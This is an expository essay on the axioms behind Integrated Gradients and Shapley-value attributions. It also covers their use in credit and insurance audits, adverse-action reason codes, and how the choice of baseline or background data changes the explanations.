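Integrated Gradients never treats a feature as unknown, so the user chooses only a baseline and a path, not a value function. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path in 2017 by claiming that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

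Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Deep SHAP, a faster approximation that Lundberg and Lee designed for neural networks, violates it because it works through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi again use $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$. Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, although both sets of attributions sum to 1.

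For path methods, symmetry is defined in terms of the model. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they must get the same attribution.

Later work has shown that both steps of the 2017 argument fail. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first step to a theorem about sharing costs. In that setting, a cost never falls when someone orders more, and nobody pays a negative share. A model's output can fall when an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back. For example, the path on which the firm's price climbs to 10 and then returns to 3 satisfies all four axioms. It gives the price an attribution of −5, even though the price went up overall and a higher price never lowers spending.

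Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of attributions along monotone paths, on which each feature only moves towards its input value. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a single baseline are both in this class, so the corrected theorem does not single out either one.

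Lerma and Lucas (2021) found the fault in the second step, in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. In all other cases, the path may bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example, in which feature $i$ has covered the fraction $t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}$ of its distance at time $t$. In the spending example, $a$ changes by 1 and moves at a steady pace, while $b$ changes by 2 and has covered only $t^4$ of its distance, so it lags behind. The attributions are

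$$\int_0^1 (1 + 2t^4)\,dt = 1.4 \quad\text{for } a, \qquad \int_0^1 (1 + t)\,8t^3\,dt = 3.6 \quad\text{for } b.$$

They sum to 5, and the method preserves symmetry, but Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 3.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight-line path without a justification. Others think they have a justification for using a different path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses its path adaptively to reduce noise in the attributions, and its appendix gives an argument that the path still preserves symmetry. But if the path depends on the model, linearity may fail, because the attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the attributions for each. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows paths based on a causal graph that the user supplies. It keeps completeness, linearity and symmetry under certain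 conditions, but gives up one of the usual axioms.

### Four ways to single out Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi tried again in 2020 with a different list of axioms, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the new proof also applied cost-sharing results to models that do not meet those results' conditions. The latest work, a 2025 paper by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, proves four characterisations, each of which starts from a set of candidate methods and adds conditions until only Integrated Gradients is left.

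| Candidates | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Any method with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Any method with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Any method with a baseline, for smooth models | A fixed way of dividing products of powers, and a continuity condition |

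The third result, as listed, also concerns smooth models. For ReLU networks, it requires either adding non-decreasing positivity or using a slightly stronger form of symmetric monotonicity.

Affine scale invariance means that a feature's units and zero point do not affect its attribution, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The curved path above does not have this property. If the firm counts its price in units of two euros, the price rises by 1 instead of 2. The path then becomes straight, and the attributions change from 1.4 and 3.6 to 2 and 3, although the spending is the same.

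This also shows why the first characterisation works. By changing units and zero points, we can make every feature that changes run from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires them all to move together, and converting back to the original units gives the straight line. The result is convincing as long as we accept a single path, but it does not exclude the Shapley value, which satisfies both conditions and averages over many paths. The other three characterisations do exclude it, but they rely on conditions that are easier to reject.

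### The same function, two answers

A few small functions with baseline $(0,0)$ show what these conditions amount to.

| Function | Input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | $(5,1)$ | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(1,3)$ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(2,3)$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $(4,3)$ | 0 and 3 | 3/2 and 3/2 |

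The cube rises from 0 to 216. In the Shapley calculation, $x_1$ adds 125 if it comes first and 216 − 1 = 215 if it comes last, so it receives the average, 170. Integrated Gradients divides the 216 in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, so $x_1$ receives 180. This split satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

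Symmetric monotonicity leads to the same answer. It requires that if one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not greater either. In the cube, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must be equal. Integrated Gradients satisfies this by giving 36 per unit to both features, while the Shapley value violates it by giving 34 to $x_1$ and 46 to $x_2$.

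Proportionality is appealing if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same kind of thing, such as euros from two investors. Suppose $x_1$ is split into five features of 1 euro each. The model now has six interchangeable features, so the Shapley value gives 36 to each, and the five that make up $x_1$ get 180 instead of 170. The Shapley value therefore depends on how the data is divided into columns, unlike Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi show more generally that if we cut every feature into more and more small steps and apply the Shapley value to the steps, the result approaches Integrated Gradients for any smooth function. But when the features are an age and an income, there is little reason to demand proportionality. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

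The fixed rule for dividing a product among its features is also open to dispute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take $x_1^{100} x_2$, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, because $x_1$ supplies 100 of the product's 101 factors. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output is zero unless both are nonzero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the Shapley answer naive. But half each is sensible if the question is what happens when a feature returns to its baseline, because the two features are then equally necessary.

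With the minimum, Integrated Gradients is the method that behaves oddly. As $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4 while $x_2$ stays at 3, the output rises from 2 to 3, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0. This happens because Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller along the line, which is $x_1$ when $x_1 < 3$ and $x_2$ when $x_1 > 3$. This violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution never falls either. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom, and here the attribution of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 3/2. With Integrated Gradients, credit for the whole output of 3 also moves abruptly from $x_1$ to $x_2$ as $x_1$ passes 3.

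For the minimum of two features at the input $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition with a baseline of zero gives each feature 1/2. Under that definition, each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes last. Their numbers would be right if an absent feature were dropped from the minimum instead of set to 0. Then $x_1$ alone is worth 5, $x_2$ alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 1. This is a different value function, but its attributions also sum to 1.

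The 2017 paper called preferring either method's answer for the minimum "somewhat subjective", and later work has not changed this. According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and cite a proof from cost sharing that no method can have all the desirable properties. They suggest choosing by context, with Integrated Gradients favoured when the features are amounts of the same thing, and the Shapley value favoured when raising a feature must never lower its attribution in a model where raising it never lowers the output.

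## Why do auditors want explanations that add up?

Explanations that add up can be useful to auditors even though the axioms do not settle the choice between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Auditors check models whose outputs cost people money, and completeness lets them account for all of an output, feature by feature. It also lets them divide the gap between two groups' average scores among the features. Researchers at a large US bank have used completeness to develop a method for choosing the reasons that lenders give to rejected applicants. Neither US credit law nor the EU's AI Act requires completeness.

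### Nothing left over

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, and give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. Users of an image classifier mostly care which label comes first, but a policyholder pays the predicted amount. If the model sets a premium of 620 euros and the average over the background data is 500, the customer can ask where the other 120 euros come from, and an explanation that covers only 80 leaves 40 unexplained.

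The shares are also in euros, so the customer can compare each one with the bill. Because every customer's explanation starts from the same 500 euros, an auditor can compare two customers. If one pays 620 euros and another pays 450, the differences between their shares sum to 170 euros.

If an auditor instead removes one feature at a time and records how much the result changes, the changes need not add up to the effect of removing all the features. Suppose a credit record contains the same late-payment flag twice. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other carries the same information, so both get zero even though late payments predict default. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the copies can be removed, which gives each copy half of the flag's effect.

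Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this loss on simulated credit records, for which they could compute the true risk of default. For each feature, they calculated how much it changes the log-odds of default once all the other features are known. Among declined applicants, these changes summed to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, depending on the simulation run. The whole record changed the log-odds by 1.39 to 1.58, so nearly half of the total change was not attributed to any feature. For 15 to 21% of applicants, the sum was clearly too large.

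Completeness therefore lets an auditor spot omissions. If an insurer deletes the postcode's 40 euros from the list, the remaining shares fall short of the 120-euro total, but checking the total does not catch euros credited to the wrong feature.

### Splitting the gap between two groups

Fairness auditors often start from the fact that a model gives one group of people lower scores on average than another. They want to know which features the gap comes from, and completeness turns this into simple arithmetic. With SHAP, each person's score is the base value $b$ plus that person's attributions. The average score of group $A$ is therefore $b$ plus the group's average attributions, and the same holds for group $B$. Subtracting one from the other cancels $b$:

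$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl(\bar\phi_{i,A} - \bar\phi_{i,B}\bigr),$$

where a bar means an average over the group. Integrated Gradients gives the same equation if everyone has the same baseline.

As an invented example, take a model that scores loan applicants in points, where more is better and the base value is 600.

| Feature | Average attribution, group A | Average attribution, group B | Gap |
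|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +15 | −5 | 20 |
| Payment history | +10 | +8 | 2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | +3 | +5 | −2 |
| Length of credit history | +12 | −18 | 30 |
| **Sum** | **+40** | **−10** | **50** |
| **Average score** | **640** | **590** | **50** |

Length of credit history accounts for 30 of the 50 points, so an auditor would first ask whether the lender can justify using it. The share of the credit limit in use narrows the gap slightly. The auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to sort them, but the model doesn't need that information as an input.

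The calculation requires the same background for everyone. If the auditor used each group's own members as its background, each group's average attributions would sum to zero, and the 50-point gap would not appear in the table.

A gap in average scores is also different from a gap in approval rates, which depends on the share of each group that clears the threshold. To split the approval gap among the features, the auditor can explain an output that is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, since its average over a group is the group's approval rate. SHAP can explain this output, but Integrated Gradients cannot, because the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

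Although the base value cancels from the total, the background can still affect the rows. In the spending example, with the earlier quarter as the baseline, quantity accounted for 2 of the difference of 5 and price for 3. With a baseline of zero units at a price of zero, each quarter's spending splits equally between quantity and price, so each accounts for 2.5 of the difference. In a model that adds up points for each feature, the background doesn't affect the rows, because each row is the difference between the two groups' average points for that feature.

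Sudjianto and Burakov apply the same step to a statistic that credit analysts call information value. They take the gap between the average log-odds of people who default and people who do not, and split it exactly among the parts of the credit record. These shares cannot be negative, because the two groups differ in the outcome that the evidence is about. When the groups are instead, for example, men and women, a share can be negative, as in the −2 row above.

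The table divides up the scores that this model gives. The auditor can't conclude from it that dropping length of credit history would narrow the gap by 30 points, because a retrained model could rely more on income or on other features that go with a short history. The auditor also can't conclude that the 30 points are unfair, because that depends on the legal and ethical question of whether a short credit history is a legitimate reason to charge someone more or refuse them credit.

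### Reason codes

A US lender that declines a loan application must give the applicant the main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Lenders usually choose these reasons from a list of short standard phrases called reason codes. To choose, they need to know which features lowered the score most and whom the applicant is being compared with.

This is easy with a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the rules on these notices, describes two acceptable methods in its *Comment for 1002.9*. Both compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average and report the features with the largest shortfalls. The average can be taken over applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or over all applicants.

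Suppose an applicant gets 60 points for payment history, 30 for length of credit history and 50 for credit use, while applicants who just passed average 85, 40 and 45. The shortfalls are 25, 10 and −5, which sum to 30, the difference between the applicant's total of 140 and the average total of 170. If the applicants who just passed are the background, the SHAP values are these shortfalls with their signs reversed, because in a model without joint effects a feature's SHAP value is its own points minus its average points. A lender with a scorecard can therefore get an additive explanation without game theory.

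Machine-learning models have no table of points, so *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the bank Wells Fargo, proposes using Shapley values instead. The lender picks an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and that profile among the features, and reports the features with the largest shares. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), also from Wells Fargo, recommends Shapley values over Integrated Gradients because lenders often use decision trees, though in its limited simulations the differences between the two methods were "not excessively big".

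Sudjianto and Burakov compare a simulated applicant with 50 others who just passed. The applicant is more than 90 days late on one account and uses 53% of a revolving credit limit, such as a credit card's. The applicant's log-odds of default are 1.76 higher, and this difference splits as follows.

| Part of the credit record | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 |
| Age of the credit file | +0.40 |
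| Revolving credit | −0.07 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 |
| Public records | −0.13 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 |

Late payments account for more than the whole gap because other parts of the record offset some of their effect. The second reason looks strange because this person's oldest account is more than 24 years old. It arises because the simulation deliberately treats young files as less risky when credit use is high. If the lender counts it as a principal reason, the lender must still disclose it, because the CFPB's comment requires the actual reasons even when the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

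According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the exact sum shows that the shares account for this particular comparison, but not that the lender chose the right reference group. When each declined applicant was compared with more similar passing applicants, the leading reason changed for 32% of simulated declines. The sum also does not determine which phrase the lender should use, because a large share for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit.

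Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) object in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that dividing up joint effects can hide the most useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values of the first two features are 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting features would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

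Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each feature would get zero, while the Shapley value gives each 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its ranking method by the purpose of the notice. One purpose is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and another is to help applicants correct errors or improve their record. The second purpose counts against splitting joint effects in the first example. That seems to me a good reason to give applicants a different kind of explanation, but an auditor who wants to account for the whole score still needs each feature's share.

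### What the law asks for

The US rules require accurate reasons but not additive ones. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give reasons that describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, notes that telling applicants their score was too low is not enough. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB says a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

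The notice therefore contains no shares that an applicant could add up. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. It accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples. A lender needs to rank the right features at the top, which a method without completeness could do. Completeness matters more inside the bank, where staff can check that the method has accounted for the whole gap before they discard the numbers.

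The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of inquiries. Lenders must still give the reasons for the decision itself.

The CFPB issued circulars on these notices in 2022 and 2023, and the first was specifically about decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and the regulation's official interpretation, neither of which the withdrawal changed.

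The legal position of fairness audits changed more when a CFPB rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule ended liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. A federal lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC. According to a legal briefing for lenders on Mondaq, disparate-impact liability also continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so lenders still have reason to find out where a gap between groups comes from.

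The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an organisation using the system bases a decision on its output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

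Neither article mentions attributions, baselines or sums. An additive explanation could help identify the main elements, but so could a method without completeness, and a list of shares alone would not explain the system's role. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Anyone relying on either article should check its start date in the text currently in force.

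### How supervisors discuss SHAP

Supervisors treat SHAP as one tool among several. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators may have to accept less explainable models if these perform better and banks manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest that regulators could limit where banks use complex models or set a minimum for the results. A Swiss banking-law commentary on the paper at cdbf.ch advises banks to include SHAP in independent reviews of their systems and to train staff in the limitations of such techniques.

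Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave US insurance regulators a more detailed assessment in February 2026, speaking in a personal capacity. *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026) lists completeness among SHAP's "mathematically nice properties" but spends far more time on whether SHAP suits the regulator's purpose. Sheh classes SHAP as a rationalisation after the fact, meaning that it fits the model's observed behaviour without claiming to reveal its actual reasoning. This describes SHAP fairly, since it only runs the model on chosen inputs. But an auditor who wants to divide up a premium cares about the model's outputs, and SHAP can divide those up without information about how the model computed them.

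Sheh's other point, which is harder to answer, is that a SHAP explanation justifies one output and a slight change in the input can invalidate it. A regulator who wants to know how an insurer's model treats customers in general may therefore do better with a model simple enough to read directly, which Sheh suggests as an alternative.

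## How much does the explanation depend on the baseline?

An auditor who accepts the case for explanations that add up still has to choose a baseline to compare the prediction with. This choice affects the size of the attributions and can make a positive one negative.

### One purchase, three baselines

In the spending example, the firm bought 2 units at a price of 3 and spent 6. Possible baselines are buying nothing at a price of 0, the earlier quarter of 1 unit at a price of 1, and a quarter in which the firm bought 4 units at a price of 1. For a product of two features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature its change from the baseline times the average of the other feature's baseline and actual values. From the baseline $(4,1)$, the quantity $a$ falls by 2 and the price averages 2, so $a$ gets −4. The price $b$ rises by 2 and the quantity averages 3, so $b$ gets 6.

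| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Share of $a$ (units) | Share of $b$ (price) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (4,1) | 4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 1.67 | 0.33 | 4 | 4.33 |

Completeness holds exactly in every row, yet $a$ ranges from −4 to 3. The last row is SHAP's explanation with all three baselines as its background. Its value of 0.33 makes quantity look almost irrelevant, although quantity's attribution has a magnitude of at least 2 against each baseline separately.

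### Why this output rather than that one?

The three explanations differ because each is for a different question: why the firm spent 6 rather than nothing, rather than the 1 it spent in the earlier quarter, or rather than the 4 it spent when it bought more units. In the last case, buying fewer units saved money, so a negative attribution for quantity is right.

Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* recommends choosing the question before computing anything. It draws on psychology research showing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the sensible background is the essays that got an A− rather than all the essays.

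A model that predicts whether borrowers will default illustrates the difference a baseline makes. The model gives a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which is too high for approval by a lender that accepts 15% of applications.

| Feature | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
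| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| **Average score of the comparison group** | **0.14** | **0.05** |

When the baseline is all applications, the last three features appear irrelevant. But 85% of those applications were rejected, so this mostly compares one rejected borrower with others. When the baseline is only the accepted applications, the same three features account for about a third of the gap.

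Averaging can also mislead on real data. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. On average over the data, the hour of the day gets an attribution of only 3 rentals, because large positive and negative values cancel. In more than 60% of the individual comparisons, it gets the largest attribution of the five features.

One suggestion is to sort the background rows into groups that produce similar attributions and average within each group. In one example, a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year gives a highly educated person a low prediction. Education's attribution is −0.01 against the whole dataset, −0.47 against a group with 2% of the rows, and +0.08 against another with 28%. A reader who sees only the overall average would conclude that education played almost no part.

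### The usual baselines

Many people choose an all-zeros baseline for convenience. But a feature equal to its baseline value always gets zero attribution, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the feature's change from the baseline, which is zero, and the Shapley calculation replaces the value with itself. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient whose blood sugar is 0 gets no attribution for it, although that level would be fatal.

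The meaning of a zero baseline can also depend on an arbitrary coding choice. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man. If the data codes men as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If it codes men as 1, gender gets −10, although the model and the man are the same. The zero baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. Affine scale invariance, the axiom that units and zero points should not matter, does not prevent this, because it assumes that we convert the baseline along with the data.

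Using the mean of each feature as the baseline gives the same attributions under both codings. But Chen and colleagues point out that the mean of the gender column is half female and half male, which describes nobody in the data. The model's output at the mean input also generally differs from its mean output. For example, the quarters $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$ average to $(2, 0.5)$, where spending is 1, but their average spending is 2.

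For images, the usual equivalent of an all-zeros baseline is a black picture, which gives dark pixels little or no attribution. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows this for a network that classifies small photographs. With a black baseline, dark pixels receive very little attribution, even though the picture contains many of them. With 1,000 random training images as the background, they receive a large amount. Giving black pixels no attribution could make sense if the aim is only to compare the image with a black picture, but people use the black picture to represent missing information, and black may be the colour of the object itself.

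Sturmfels and colleagues compared alternative baselines in 2020, using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Setting each pixel to the value furthest from its own ensures that no pixel matches its baseline, but the result is close to a negative of the photograph, so it still contains much of the original information. A blurred copy mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so pixels in smooth areas barely change and get little credit, while edges get a lot. In a picture of random noise, some pixels match the original by chance, although averaging over many noise pictures evens this out. Training images are real pictures, but attributions averaged over them need more samples to stabilise.

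In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that black images and random noise are both unlike anything in the training data, so explanations that use them as baselines may be irrelevant. They suspect that no single baseline can both suit all inputs and stay close to the data.

Random values cause a similar problem in tabular data. When Merrick and Taly sampled the income model's background uniformly from each feature's range, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other features received almost none. The person being explained had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. But nearly every reference person had some, because a number drawn at random from the range is almost never exactly zero.

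Testing has not settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, removed the pixels with the largest attributions, and measured how far the score for the right class fell. Training images and noise did well as baselines, and a blurred copy of the photograph did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. They suspected that each baseline might do best when the test removes pixels in a way that matches it. The results of Goh and colleagues fit this suspicion. They replaced pixels with random noise, and the score fell faster with a noise baseline than with a black one on both networks they tried.

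Judging explanations by eye does not work either. Sturmfels and colleagues changed pictures of handwritten digits so that the brightness of one corner revealed the correct label. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, drew convincing outlines of the digits. Integrated Gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the corner the network had used, although that explanation looks wrong.

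### An average prediction that nobody has

With training data as the background, the explanation is of why the model gave this output rather than its average output. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that there may be no case with the average output, so it may not be what anyone would have expected. If a model gives half of all applicants a 5% chance of default and the other half 95%, the average is 50%, which is not the prediction for any applicant. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over many contrasts is a sensible summary, because research on explanation finds that people regard some contrasts as much more meaningful than others.

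Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, addresses the first objection with a method that keeps the average output as the reference but uses only real rows whose predictions are close to it. Its software starts with a window containing a fixed number of rows with predictions nearest the average, then shifts the window up or down until the rows' mean prediction matches the average as closely as possible. The ordinary SHAP software then uses these rows as its background.

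Suppose the firm's average quarterly spending is 2. Several backgrounds have this average, and for each one, the attributions for the quarter with spending of 6 sum to 4.

| Background quarters | Spending in them | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (4,1) | 0 and 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| (1,2) and (2,1) | 2 and 2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| (1,2) only | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (2,1) only | 2 | 0 | 4 |

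The objection applies to the first background because the firm did not spend 2 in either quarter. The second fits Hentschel's method better. The last two rows show that even a background with the right output in every row does not determine the shares. Hentschel acknowledges this, and relies on all the available rows near the average instead of a hand-picked one.

The method works less well when hardly any rows have predictions near the average. For the model with predictions of 5% and 95%, the window would have to widen until it included applicants from both extremes, which brings back the original problem. Hentschel recommends reporting how many rows the method kept and their average prediction. The method can also use a different reference level, such as the threshold for a decision. For a rejected applicant, the threshold seems a better choice than the average, because they want to know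 what separates them from people who just passed. For text, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) uses a related idea of neutrality and fills in missing words with replacements that carry as little information as possible about the answer.

The number of background rows matters too. When Merrick and Taly used 100 random rows for the bicycle prediction, the hour of the day was attributed −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the whole test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so even the sign of the first estimate was probably wrong. The sum check can't detect such errors because it passes for any 100 rows. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so an interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many. The SHAP documentation recommends as few as 100 rows, and the Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied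 more than 100.

Hentschel's method selects the background without random sampling, so two analysts with the same model, data and window size get the same background. They can still get different attributions if they choose different window sizes or reference levels.

### Keeping the baseline and changing the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* keeps the black baseline but takes a different path from it to the photograph. It changes the least important pixels first instead of changing all the pixels together, which leaves less noise outside the object.

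Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for a path that avoids regions where the model's output changes steeply. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, looks for the shortest path, where length is measured by how much the output changes along the path. For images, they start with the straight line and bend it away from steep regions, with a penalty for moving too far from the straight line.

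With a black baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives almost no credit to the black jets in one photograph, while a method that integrates along a bent path highlights them. Along such a path, a pixel that starts and ends black can brighten and darken again, and may receive credit for those changes. But that credit comes from the path's detour, since the pixel is the same in the photograph and the baseline.

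Salek and Enguehard tested the new method on 100 photographs by masking the pixels with the largest attributions and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. It scored 0.27, against 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, 0.20 for the guided version and 0.16 for a random ranking. It took about 14 minutes per photograph, roughly 840 times as long as Integrated Gradients. They report no confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

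Their theoretical argument is weaker. They propose an axiom called no-cancellation completeness, under which the absolute values of the attributions must sum to the absolute change in output. They claim to prove that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the shortest. A counterexample is $f = a - b$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$. The slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path attributes 2 to $a$ and −1 to $b$. The absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom. The proof assumes that a shortest path always follows the steepest slope up or down, but a path that does so from $(0,0)$ never reaches $(2,1)$.

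The axiom is also undesirable because features often push the output in opposite directions. Relative to the baseline $(4,1)$, the firm saved money by buying fewer units but spent more because the price rose. One path that satisfies the axiom lowers the price to 0, cuts the quantity from 4 to 2 while the units are free, and then raises the price to 3. The quantity gets an attribution of 0 and the price gets −4 + 6 = 2, so the explanation omits the saving from buying fewer units.

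In this example, the baseline matters more than the path, provided each feature only moves from its baseline value towards its input value. Depending on the path, the share of $a$ is between 1 and 3 for the baseline $(1,1)$, and between −6 and −2 for the baseline $(4,1)$. Whether quantity counts as raising or lowering the spending depends only on the baseline, because the price stays positive along every such path, so buying more always costs more.

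### Choosing the comparison group on purpose

Dependence on the baseline can also be useful. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explain a model that uses US health survey data to predict whether people will die within 15 years. When they compare a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex dominate the explanation, because the population includes many women and younger people. Epidemiologists would be more likely to compare him with other older men. Sex then gets no attribution, age gets less, and physical activity gets much more, because he is active for his age.

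One recommendation is to group people by meaningful features that they cannot change, such as age and sex, and use the person's own group as the background. This makes the features that the person might change stand out. It also avoids some unrealistic combinations of old and young people's data, a problem that grows when features are correlated. In a test that removed features in order of attribution, the matched background did much better than the general population. The test partly favored the matched background, because it replaced removed features with the average for older men, the same group that the matched background uses for comparison.

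Matching the baseline on a feature also removes that feature from the explanation. Suppose an insurer charges 300 euros, plus 200 for drivers under 25, plus 1 euro for every 100 kilometres driven in a year. A 22-year-old who drives 20,000 kilometres pays 700. Of the insurer's customers, 10% are under 25. Customers drive 12,000 kilometres a year on average, and those under 25 average 15,000.

| | Compared with all customers | Compared with customers under 25 |
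|---|---|---|
| Average premium of the group | 440 | 650 |
| Share of age | 180 | 0 |
| Share of distance | 80 | 50 |
| Sum | 260 | 50 |

Both explanations satisfy completeness. The second is more useful to a driver who wants to pay less, since driving less is the only option. But age would get 0 even if the surcharge were 2,000 euros, so the second explanation is useless to an auditor who wants to know how the insurer treats young drivers, and an insurer that wanted to hide the surcharge would have a reason to prefer it.

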